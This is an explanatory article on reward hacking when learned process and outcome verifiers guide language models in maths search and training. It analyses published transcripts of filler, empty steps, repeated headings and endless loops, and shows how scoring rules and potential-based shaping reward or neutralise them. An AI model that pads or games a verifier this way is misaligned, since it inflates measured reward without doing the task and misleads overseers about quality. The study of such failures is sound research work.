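# Repetitive output as reward hacking when a learned verifier guides a language model

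## How a learned verifier guides a language model, and what counts as reward hacking

A learned verifier is a model trained to score the solutions that a language model writes. Developers use it in search and in training. In search, the language model writes many candidates for a full solution or for the next line, and a program keeps those with the highest scores. In training, the scores serve as rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring text more likely. Both uses can raise accuracy on mathematics problems, but they also sometimes produce solutions that repeat a line over and over, print headings with nothing under them, or continue long after the answer with remarks such as "we're done". The verifier does not lower its scores for this text.

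A program can check a model's answer exactly only when the correct answer is known. The result is a verifiable reward, but this check usually leaves the reasoning before the answer unexamined. A learned verifier can score new problems and unfinished solutions, but its score is a prediction and can be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that verifiers scoring single steps make it possible again to game the reward, which exact checks on final answers had prevented.

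### Steps, and the two kinds of verifier

Take a short problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? A good solution has three lines:

1. 4 trays of 12 rolls make 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
2. After selling 30, the baker has 48 − 30 = 18 rolls.
3. The answer is 18.

The language model that writes the solution is called the policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defined it as a map from the problem and the steps so far to the next step. A step is usually the text between two line breaks. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned its model to write one step per line. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) got the same layout by putting four worked examples in the prompt.

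Splitting text into steps at line breaks is only a convention. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that score every token (a word or piece of a word), merge neighbouring steps, or choose where to split based on a model's confidence. When text is split at line breaks, a bare heading or "Let's check our work" counts as a step, just like 4 × 12 = 48.

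An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether final answers are right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). For each training problem in GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, they sampled 100 solutions, labelled each one 1 or 0 by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the label. The usual training loss for a label y and a predicted score r between 0 and 1 is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which is small when r is close to y. The labels contain some errors, because a solution that miscalculates twice but still reaches the correct answer gets a 1.

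A process reward model (PRM) scores each step based on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. Its training loss is the same expression summed over the steps. Unlike an ORM, it requires a label for each step.

### Where step labels come from

Some step labels come from human graders. Uesato and colleagues showed graders a solution and asked for the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They counted every step before the mistake as correct and every step from there on as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and used three grades. A positive step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and it makes progress towards the solution. A neutral step meets every condition except progress, and any other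 step is negative.

The neutral grade nearly matches the definition of filler, and it caused trouble during labelling. In an early phase, the graders built solutions interactively. They labelled several candidate steps, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Lightman and colleagues report that these solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences" of reasonable-sounding neutral steps that made very slow progress. They switched to labelling solutions generated in full beforehand. When they later turned the verifier's output into scores, they counted neutral as positive.

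The cheaper source of labels is sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut the solution off after the step, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how many of the completions ended correctly. With N completions there are two ways to turn the count into a label:

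- The hard estimate is 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft estimate is the number of correct completions divided by N.

Suppose N is 8, the number Wang and colleagues used. After the line 4 × 12 = 48, perhaps seven completions reach 18, so the soft estimate is 0.875 and the hard estimate is 1. After the faulty line 4 × 12 = 46, perhaps one completion corrects the error and reaches 18. The soft estimate drops to 0.125, but the hard estimate is still 1, so the wrong step gets the top label. Wang and colleagues trained on hard estimates because they fit a standard training pipeline. Snell and colleagues used soft estimates from 16 completions per step, after finding that a verifier trained on Lightman's human labels was easy to exploit with their own model.

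Liu and colleagues distinguish between a step's correctness, which human labels record, and its value, which sampled labels record. Value is how likely success is from that point on, so a step can be correct without making success any likelier. For example, if we add the line "So there are 48 rolls" after the first step of the baker's solution, a grader looking for mistakes finds none, but the sampled label probably stays near 0.875 because the completions start from much the same position as before.

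Comparing whole solutions requires a scoring rule that turns the step scores into one number, and five such rules are in common use. If a PRM gives the baker's three steps 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the rules produce the following scores.

| Scoring rule | Computation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last | score of the final step | 0.95 |
| Minimum | lowest step score | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 | 0.68 |
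| Mean | (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95 | 2.65 |

Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, and they read the product as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score, and Snell and colleagues used the last one.

### Three search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The policy writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores each, and the program returns the one with the highest score. A weighted variant, which Snell and colleagues used, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose two solutions to the baker's problem answer 18 and score 0.6 and 0.5, while a third answers 16 and scores 0.9. Plain best-of-N returns 16, but the weighted variant returns 18 because the two scores for 18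 add up to 1.1.

Beam search brings the verifier in before the solution is finished, so it needs scores for partial solutions. Snell and colleagues' version has two settings, the number of beams N and the beam width M, and runs like this:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each candidate with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps from each survivor, which brings the total back to N, and go back to scoring.

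The loop runs until the solutions end or it reaches a cap, which was 40 rounds in the experiments. Weighted best-of-N then picks the answer from the N final candidates.

With N = 4 and M = 2, the baker's problem might produce these first steps and scores: "4 × 12 = 48" at 0.90, "We need to find how many rolls are left" at 0.92, "4 × 12 = 46" at 0.30, and "4 + 12 = 16" at 0.10. The search keeps the top two and generates two continuations of each for the next round. One of the two does the multiplication, and the other restates the question. The restatement isn't wrong and may well lead to 18, but it uses up a round, and nothing in the procedure stops the search from keeping another restatement in the next one.

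Lookahead search differs from beam search only in how it scores a candidate step. From each candidate, the policy writes up to k further steps, always taking its most likely next token, and the PRM's score at the end of that continuation becomes the candidate's score. Beam search is the case k = 0. The score of the faulty line 4 × 12 = 46 now depends on the steps that follow from it, which should make the estimate more accurate if the PRM is accurate. Lookahead also takes more compute. Snell and colleagues count it as N × (k + 1) samples.

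In all three procedures the policy's weights stay the same from start to finish.

### Training on the same scores

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy's weights. The policy generates solutions, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. An ORM gives one reward at the end of the solution, while a PRM can give one after every step, as in the training runs of Wang and colleagues. With per-step rewards, the standard objective is their expected sum. Most systems subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. Uesato and colleagues instead used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for high-scoring solutions and fine-tuning the policy to imitate them.

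### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving the goal it was meant to measure, or while harming that goal. In the baker's problem, the verifier's score is meant to track whether the reasoning leads soundly to 18. Suppose a solution adds ten lines reading "18 rolls are left" and its score stays high or rises. The answer is still right, and the repetition does little more than bore the reader, but it wastes computation and can crowd better candidates out of a search. It also shows that the score isn't measuring what it was meant to measure.

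Over-optimisation is a trend across many problems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward, which the system computes, lowers the true reward. It calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Single cases of reward hacking can occur well before that stage, while average accuracy is still rising. The decline can also occur without training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall when their verifier chose among more than 400 solutions. They attributed this to solutions that fool the verifier.

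The term "reward hacking" suits training well, because the policy changes in response to the reward. It fits search only loosely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, write that reinforcement learning builds the reward into the weights permanently, while search uses it as a temporary guide, discards it when the task ends and leaves the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues do extend the term to models with fixed weights that receive feedback in their context and adapt to it. But in best-of-N and beam search as described above, the policy never receives the scores, so it can't respond to them. If "exploiting" is the right word, it applies to the search procedure, which samples widely and keeps whatever scores highest.

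Repetition can be selected or learned. In selected repetition, the policy could always write the repeated line, and the search picked it out. In learned repetition, the policy's weights have changed to make the line more likely. In principle, it is easy to tell which kind is present by removing the verifier and sampling one solution. Selected repetition then falls back to the rate at which the policy repeats itself anyway, while learned repetition stays.

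Search can produce text that the policy would almost never write on its own. Suppose the policy writes a filler line as its next step 5% of the time, whatever came before. The chance of ten in a row in a single sample is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose a search draws 16 candidates each round and keeps the one with the highest score, and filler always scores highest. The chance that at least one of the 16 is filler is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, so the chance of ten filler lines in a row is about three in a thousand. Search has made this repetition tens of billions of times more likely without changing the policy.

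A policy can also learn repetition from outputs that a verifier has selected. In one version of expert iteration, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, continued for up to 15 steps, and then fine-tuned the policy on the results. If such a search selects filler, the next policy trains on it.

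## Published transcripts of repetitive output

The clearest printed examples come from two papers. Snell and colleagues print six beam-search solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, with the PRM's score after every step. Their policy was PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, print two responses from policies that they trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. Beam search selected the repetitive solutions in the first paper, whereas the policies in the second may have learned to repeat themselves during training.

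### Nine steps after the right answer

One of the beam-search problems asks how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The answer is 40. The table gives the whole solution, with the calculations shortened and the filler quoted verbatim.

| Step | Text | PRM score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 dap is 1.75 yaps | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1 yap is 0.6 baps | 0.32 |
| 3 | "And we can plug these values in to find the answer." | 0.31 |
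| 4 | 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 5 | 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.87 |
| 6 | The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| 7 | "And we're done!" | 0.91 |
| 8 | "And that is our final answer." | 0.90 |
| 9 | (empty) | 0.91 |
| 10 | 40 daps equal 42 baps | 0.90 |
| 11 | "And we're done!" | 0.91 |
| 12 | "And that is our final answer." | 0.90 |
| 13 to 15 | (empty) | 0.64 each |

The mathematics is finished at step 6. The next six steps are filler, which keeps the score within 0.02 of its peak without raising it. Step 3, in the middle of the solution, is also filler. The text introduces a calculation that never follows, and the score changes by 0.01.

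This PRM estimates the chance of success, and once the solution has stated 40, "And we're done!" presumably does little to change that chance, so a score of about 0.9 is a reasonable prediction. But the score includes no penalty for a wasted step.

The search kept a step at 0.91 even though the same solution had just scored 0.92, because beam search compares candidate next steps with each other and never with the solution's earlier version. A filler step survives if it scores higher than the other candidates. Snell and colleagues don't print the rejected candidates, so we can't tell whether any of them was better. Perhaps every surviving solution had already reached 40 and the policy had only closing remarks left to write.

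The PRM penalizes filler only in the three empty steps at the end. Steps 9 and 13 are both empty and both follow "And that is our final answer.", but step 9 scores 0.91 and step 13 scores 0.64. Since the steps and the lines before them are identical, the difference in score must come from something further back. Perhaps a long run of closing remarks makes a proper ending less likely, but Snell and colleagues offer no explanation.

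The drop matters because Snell and colleagues choose the final answer by weighted best-of-N on last-step scores. This solution would have contributed 0.92 to the total for 40 if it had stopped at step 6, but after nine more steps it contributes 0.64. Filler can therefore make a correct answer less likely to be chosen, even when the calculations stay the same.

### A repeated line, and a remark that gains three points

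Another beam-search solution computes 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361, which is (21 + 19)² = 1600. The score climbs from 0.33 to 0.90 as the solution reaches 1600. The next step repeats the line and scores 0.91. The score peaks at 0.95 just before the remark "That's our answer.", which scores 0.93. Three more lines restate the result, at 0.93, 0.93 and 0.94. Unlike the solution about daps, this one then ends properly, with an answer line that scores 0.91.

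The goal in a third problem is to find the point on the line y = −x + 6 that is equally far from (10, −10) and the origin. The derivation leads to the correct point, (8, −2), but the PRM scores most of it close to zero. The step that gives this point scores 0.36, and the next step, "That's correct.", scores 0.39. The remark contains no mathematics, so nothing justifies the increase, except perhaps that the policy tends to write such remarks after correct work.

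Gains of 0.01 and 0.03 are small, and one transcript can't show whether the PRM consistently scores such lines higher or the gains are noise. Still, a gap of 0.01 is enough to decide between two otherwise equal candidates.

All three solutions reach the right answer, so they can't themselves account for lost accuracy. Snell and colleagues cite the daps transcript as a sign that search was exploiting the PRM, and they think exploitation is probably why extra search brought diminishing returns in accuracy. If filler was part of the cause, it must have worked indirectly, for instance by lowering a right answer's total or by taking up places in the beam.

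They also report the opposite symptom, where heavy search produced solutions of only one or two steps. Scoring by the last step allows this, because a single line with a high score can outrank a full derivation. In the baker's problem, the bare line "The answer is 18" at 0.93 would beat a three-line solution that ends at 0.92. A wrong bare line with the same score would also win, which would reduce accuracy more directly than a string of closing remarks. Zhang and colleagues saw responses become similarly short in training when they changed the formula that turned scores into rewards, and they counted this as reward hacking too. Penalizing length alone would discourage the filler but could encourage these overly short solutions.

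### Headings with nothing under them

Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba. They split its responses into steps at double line breaks, so a heading alone could receive its own score.

Their first transcript contains the clearest repeated heading published so far. The question gives an arithmetic sequence with a₄ + a₆ = 18 and asks for the sum of the first nine terms, with 99, 81, 72 and 63 as the options. The response goes through these stages:

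1. It sets out the standard formulas under numbered headings and correctly derives a₁ + 4d = 9, where a₁ is the first term and d the difference between neighbouring terms.
2. It needs only 9 × 9 = 81 to finish, but writes 9 · 99.
3. It starts again with "Let's solve this problem step-by-step." and prints the heading for the sequence formula, this time without the formula.
4. It prints "Sum of the first 9 terms:" three times, numbered 2, 3 and 4, with nothing underneath.
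5. It switches to "Let's solve the first 9 terms:", also three times, and then breaks down into the fragments "Let" and "Let9".

At first, each heading introduced a formula. After the restart, only the headings remain, and their wording stays the same while their numbers increase. A filter that looked for identical lines would therefore miss the repetition when it begins.

The repeated text in the second transcript is unrelated to the problem, which is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of a set of items. The response defines the four sets, copies the totals and notes that 437 residents own exactly two of the items and 234 own exactly three. Two equations would then give the answer, 73, but the response starts repeating "Find the values of f(x) in [-pi / 4]". The problem contains no function f, and the interval has only one endpoint. The repeated line later becomes a request for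 maximum and minimum values, and then just "The values of f(x) in".

Zhang and colleagues present both responses as reward hacking, but they don't print step scores or name the reward model used for either one. The transcripts therefore show that the policy loops, but not how the reward model scored the repetition. A high score for the f(x) lines would mean that the reward model was ignoring the question. A high score for the headings would be a milder error, since "Sum of the first 9 terms:" is relevant and contains nothing false.

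A bare heading also fits a pattern that *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes as a common form of reward hacking, in which a "stylistic or templated behavior" raises the reward for nearly every token of a response without making the response more correct. The policy can print a heading in a solution to any problem.

A brief look through the literature found no comparable transcript from search alone. The beam-search solutions contain closing remarks, empty steps and repeated lines, but no recurring heading. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) study over-optimisation in search with fixed weights. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer, and they analyse how noisy scores let non-viable candidates push out viable ones. By that definition,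 the daps solution is still viable after "And we're done!" because it can still end with 40. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover padding after a correct answer.

### The repeat score

To follow repetition over thousands of responses, Zhang and colleagues use a number between 0 and 1 that they call the repeat score. The calculation has four parts:

1. Put the text in lower case, make the quotation marks uniform, and delete code and formulas.
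2. Split what remains into words, numbers and basic punctuation marks, each of which counts as one token.
3. List every sequence of n neighbouring tokens and compute Repetition-n = 1 − (number of different sequences ÷ total number of sequences).
4. Do this for n = 2 and n = 3, and take the larger result.

Suppose a solution to the baker's problem ends "18 rolls are left. 18 rolls are left. 18 rolls are left." Counting full stops, that is 15 tokens and 14 neighbouring pairs. Only five pairs are distinct: "18 rolls", "rolls are", "are left", "left ." and ". 18". Repetition-2 is therefore 1 − 5/14, or about 0.64. Five of the 13 triples are distinct, so Repetition-3 is about 0.62. The repeat score is 0.64. With ten copies of the sentence it would be 1 − 5/49, or about 0.90, and more copies would bring it closer to 1.

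On a continuous text, counting triples never changes the maximum, which always equals Repetition-2, because a repeated passage of k tokens contains k − 1 repeated pairs but only k − 2 repeated triples.

The score measures repeated wording, not filler. In the ending "18 rolls are left. So we are done. That is the final answer.", two of the three sentences are filler, but the repeat score is 0 because no pair of tokens occurs twice. Empty steps don't affect the score either, because they contain no tokens.

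Deleting the formulas causes the opposite error. Suppose three lines of sound algebra each read "So we get" followed by a different equation and a full stop. Without the equations, the text is "so we get ." three times, which has 11 pairs, four of them distinct. The repeat score is 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64, the same as for the three identical sentences about rolls. A moderate score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a single mathematical solution is repetitive. A rise during training, with the same policy and the same kind of problem, is better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues use the score mainly to plot such changes.

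### Five symptoms

The transcripts contain five kinds of repetitive or empty output, and a single solution can pass through several of them.

| Symptom | Published example | Produced by | Step scores | Effect on the repeat score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing remarks | "And we're done!" | Beam search, Snell and colleagues | 0.91 both times | None until the wording recurs |
| Empty steps | Blank steps after 40 | Beam search, Snell and colleagues | 0.91 once, then 0.64 three times | None |
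| Repeated lines | The line that reaches 1600 | Beam search, Snell and colleagues | 0.90, then 0.91 | Counts the words but not the formula |
| Repeated headings | "Sum of the first 9 terms:" | Training, Zhang and colleagues | Not printed | Raises it |
| Loops that never end | "Find the values of f(x)" | Training, Zhang and colleagues | Not printed | Pushes it towards 1 |

The loops "never end" only in the sense that the policy stops making progress and reaches no answer, because every system has a cap on length, such as the 8,192 tokens per response that Zhang and colleagues allowed in training. The closing remarks differ from the loops because they come after the work is complete. A user could delete everything after step 6 of the daps solution and lose nothing, but deleting the f(x) lines would still leave the problem without an answer.

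The worst examples all come from training, but eight hand-picked transcripts from two different policies are too few to show that search produces mild filler and training produces breakdown.

### How often, and because of what

Neither paper counts these cases by hand. Snell and colleagues write of "some instances" of repetitive endings and call their printed solutions select examples. Zhang and colleagues say that repetition is the typical form of reward hacking in their training runs and support this with curves of the repeat score. Their two transcripts illustrate that claim but can't establish how common any one symptom, such as repeated headings, was.

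The cause is even harder to determine from a transcript, because neither paper prints the same policy's solutions to the same problems without the verifier. Snell and colleagues do print something close, from separate experiments in which they fine-tuned the same base model to revise its own earlier attempts. No verifier chose the individual steps of those attempts, yet the revised solutions contain many similar remarks. One, on multiplying in base 8, has "Right." on its own line and ends with "Correct." Others contain "Yep." and "That's correct.", the same words that gained 0.03 in the beam search.

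Repeated wording appears there too. In one attempt at an algebra problem, at least eight lines begin "So we want to find the greatest possible value of", each followed by a slightly simplified expression. Most of those lines make some progress, so they aren't filler, but they would raise the repeat score.

These examples make it unlikely that the PRM introduced the remarks, although they are also hand-picked and the fine-tuned model isn't identical to the policy in the beam search. The policy would probably have written the remarks without the PRM, and the search may have kept them more often than chance would.

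## Why common scoring rules fail to penalise a repeated step

The verifier that scored the daps transcript may have been working as intended when it gave closing remarks almost the same score as the answer. A PRM predicts either whether a step is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed, and a repeated line can score well on either measure. The scoring rule then determines whether the repetition is rewarded.

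### Correct but useless steps

A repeated line such as "4 × 12 = 48" is as correct as the original, so a verifier trained only to predict correctness isn't trained to score the copy lower. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines the reward as also representing whether a step is logical and follows from the previous steps. A repeated line meets those criteria too, because every statement follows from itself. A bare heading such as "Sum of the first 9 terms:" contains no claim and so can't be false, but the verifier still has to score it.

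Lightman's neutral grade, for sound steps that make no progress, could help separate repeated steps from useful ones. But *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which trained verifiers on those labels, also counted neutral steps as positive, which removed the distinction. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) gives each step one score for validity and another for redundancy. Its validity score adds the probabilities of "neutral" and "positive", which worked better than using "positive" alone. Counting neutral steps as valid makes sense for finding errors, since a neutral step isn't an error. But a good error score can therefore miss repetition completely, so a second score is needed to detect it.

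### Cutting text at line breaks

A bare heading gets its own score only because of where the program cuts the text. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls cutting at line breaks "rigid segmentation" and notes that the field has no principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues that cutting at double line breaks splits up connected ideas and produces very many steps in long reasoning. It instead replaces the line breaks with spaces and has a language model divide the text again by meaning. *PRPO* (2026) cuts where the policy is most uncertain about its next token and keeps the cuts at least a minimum number of tokens apart.

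Either method would probably join a heading to the calculation below it, so the two would share one score. A long run of repeated headings could still fill a segment by itself.

The claim that cutting at line breaks encourages repeated headings is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have counted repeats under different cutting rules. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) comes closest, but it measured only accuracy when a PRM guided a policy through mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.9% with cuts at double line breaks, 77.2% with cuts every 128 tokens, and 73.0% with cuts every 64 tokens. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep cutting at line breaks, whatever the effect on headings. Doing so could even discourage repeated headings, since the survey reports that PRMs sometimes penalise a valid partial step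 when the cut falls at an awkward point.

### Scores that estimate success

A verifier trained on sampled completions can score filler highly for a different reason. It estimates the chance of success from the whole text so far, so a useless step still gets a high score if the steps before it were good.

The two kinds of verifier suit different scoring rules. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) accepts taking the product or minimum of the step scores when each score is the probability that one step is correct. It advises against both when the scores estimate eventual success, because those estimates depend on each other. If the chance of success is 0.9 after each of five steps, the solution has a 0.9 chance of success. Multiplying the five scores gives 0.59 because it counts the same risk five times. For these verifiers, the last score is a better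 choice and gave clearly better best-of-N results. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* similarly found that the last score did rather badly with verifiers trained on human step labels and much better with those trained on sampled labels.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) departs from this advice. It takes the product of the step scores for verifiers trained as yes-or-no classifiers, including one built by the Math-Shepherd method, whose labels estimate success. For verifiers that output other kinds of score, it takes the minimum.

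### Ten repeats under five scoring rules

Suppose a solution has five steps that score 0.9 each, and a padded version adds ten repeats of the last line, each also scoring 0.9. The table compares the two, then makes the same comparison for a solution whose third step scores only 0.3.

| Scoring rule | Five steps at 0.9 | With ten repeats | One step at 0.3 | With ten repeats | Effect of repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
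| Sum | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 12.9 | Always rewards them |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | Rewards them after a low score |
| Last | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Tolerates them |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tolerates them |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 | Punishes them, like any other step |

The sum is the most dangerous rule, because any step with a positive score adds to it. In training, it also rewards the policy for not finishing, since the reward stops when the solution does. If every step scores 0.9, a solution that idles until a 40-step cap gets 36 points, while one that stops after five steps gets 4.5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or a delayed ending.

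Repeated steps can raise the mean score, even though the mean divides by length. If a solution has n steps with mean score m, adding k repeats at score s changes the mean by k(s − m)/(n + k), which is positive whenever s is higher than m. This often happens with a verifier that estimates success, because it gives low scores to early steps, when the problem is still unsolved. In the daps transcript, the mean rises from 0.54 at step 6, where the answer appears, to 0.72 after six filler steps that add no new mathematics.

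A verifier can block this gain by giving the repeats low scores too. Under Uesato's labelling, every step after the first major mistake is incorrect, so a verifier trained on those labels should give a low score even to a true step that follows an error.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a training reward that includes a mean of this kind. The reward is 0.4 times the share of steps that the PRM marks correct, plus 0.6 times the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. If three of five steps are correct, the share contributes 0.24, and adding ten trivially correct steps raises that to 0.35. They report that a policy split its work into needless sub-steps, which they call "step inflation".

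The last score and the minimum give filler no systematic advantage. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, but it can raise the last score if the filler happens to score slightly higher than the line before it, as "That's correct." did in one of the beam-search transcripts.

Only the product lowers the score of the padded solution, and it does so by penalising length rather than repetition. Fifteen necessary steps at 0.9 would also come to 0.21, and a careless five-step solution at 0.75 per step would score higher, at 0.24. The penalty also shrinks as the verifier becomes more confident. At 0.99 per step, ten repeats lower the score by less than a tenth, and at 1 they don't lower it at all. The product therefore penalises repetition least when the repeated line is true and the verifier is confident in it.

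*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how strongly the product favours shorter text. Each problem had 32 candidate solutions. Zheng deleted one step from a solution, replaced another candidate with the shortened copy, and checked whether the verifier's choice changed. The test covered seven scoring models on two sets of mathematics problems, and it compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product of n scores.

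On average, the choice changed 9.6 percentage points more often under the product. The gap was 10.1 points compared with the minimum and 12.7 compared with the last score. Zheng also checked a subset covering 96% of the cases, in which the new copy hadn't displaced either rule's original winner. In that subset, every change of choice was to the shortened copy. Deleting a step is the reverse of padding, so the result supports the arithmetic, although the experiment didn't test inserted repeats.

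The effect ranged from 0.7 points, with a Qwen-family verifier on GSM8K, to 26.7 points. With that Qwen verifier and the original candidates, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions for 121 of 500 problems, but each selected 447 correct answers. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change the text a user reads without changing accuracy.

These length effects matter less during a beam search than at its end. In each round, unfinished candidates have the same number of steps, so the sum ranks them as the mean does, and the product ranks them as the geometric mean does. The rules differ when comparing finished solutions of different lengths, or when a policy in training can vary the length of its output.

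### Rewarding the change in score

The scores could instead reward each step for what it changes. Write V₀ for the estimated chance of success before the first step and Vₜ for the estimate after step t. Step t then earns Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. Over a solution of T steps, the rewards add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀.

When each step's score is the change in the verifier's estimate, the total is a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels. A filler step that leaves the estimate unchanged earns zero.

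In the daps transcript, the two conversions that lead to the answer would earn 0.29 and 0.27. The six filler steps after the answer would earn between −0.01 and 0.01 each and −0.02 in total, and the first of the three blank lines at the end would lose 0.26. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the changes in score cannot add up to more than 1, however long the solution is, whereas a sum of raw scores can grow without limit.

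V₀ is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the total ranks finished solutions as the last-step rule does. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for language-model training, where the step rewards add up to the score of the final response if the bare question is scored at zero. Best-of-N therefore picks the same solution whether it rewards changes or uses the last-step rule. Rewarding changes does affect which steps get credit in training and which ones survive a beam search that extends several partial solutions at once. In both cases, a zero reward for filler removes the incentive to add it but doesn't penalise it.

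### Potential-based shaping

Long before language models wrote mathematics, reinforcement-learning researchers knew that an agent could collect the same reward repeatedly without finishing its task. Designers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called shaping, to help an agent learn a task with a distant goal. In one well-known failure, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its destination and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap.

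Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward. Their solution uses a potential, Φ(s), which is any function that assigns a number to each state s the agent can be in. A move from s to s′ earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if Φ is a poor guide. With γ = 1 and the verifier's estimate as Φ, F is the change in score from the previous section.

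The proof is the same telescoping argument. *PhysEDA* (2026) includes the discount and shows that the extra rewards over T moves add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first and last states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that when episodes end, the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero in every final state. The total is then −Φ(s₀) for every solution, and the true reward alone decides which policy is best. If a developer leaves the verifier's score in place at the end, the policy can still gain extra reward from any final text that the verifier overrates.

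*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that "a loop earns nothing", as people sometimes summarise the theorem, is too strong. Single moves around a loop can earn a positive reward. The theorem guarantees only that the total is the same for every policy, so none can gain by looping. A cyclist who completes a lap is back in the same state, but repeating a line makes a solution longer, so the repeat earns zero only if the verifier gives the longer text the same score.

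Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a closely related result for step rewards in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected total reward that a reference policy would go on to collect. For any reference policy, if each step is rewarded by its advantage, the best policy under these rewards is also the best policy for the original task. Rewarding the expected total itself, without subtracting its value before the step, does not guarantee this.

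The counterexample has two moves. The first leads to b or c and gives no reward. At b, the second move gives a reward of 1 or 0, and at c it gives 2/3 or 1/2. The reference policy always makes the worse second move, so its expected reward is 0 from b and 1/2 from c. The table shows the reward a learner would get on each route if it made the better second move.

| Route | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
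| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Choosing by the sum of values selects c and loses a third of a point. The sum counts the prospect of 1/2 once on arrival at c and again when the second move yields its reward. Filler raises the score through the same double counting, since each extra step adds credit again for a success that earlier steps had already made likely.

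### Progress under a prover policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built process advantage verifiers on this principle. These verifiers predict progress, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. The base policy writes the steps, but the chance measured is that of a second policy, the prover, succeeding if it took over and finished the solution.

Beam search that ranks partial solutions by raw estimates of success can keep a harmful step and discard a useful one. If one partial solution already looks promising, a step that lowers its chance of success by 0.05 can outrank a step that raises a weaker solution's chance by 0.20.

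Using the base policy as its own prover adds nothing in training, because standard algorithms already compute the base policy's advantages. A very strong prover doesn't help much either. If it can solve the problem from any point, its chance of success is the same before and after every step, so every step scores about zero. The same happens with a very weak prover, because it fails from every point.

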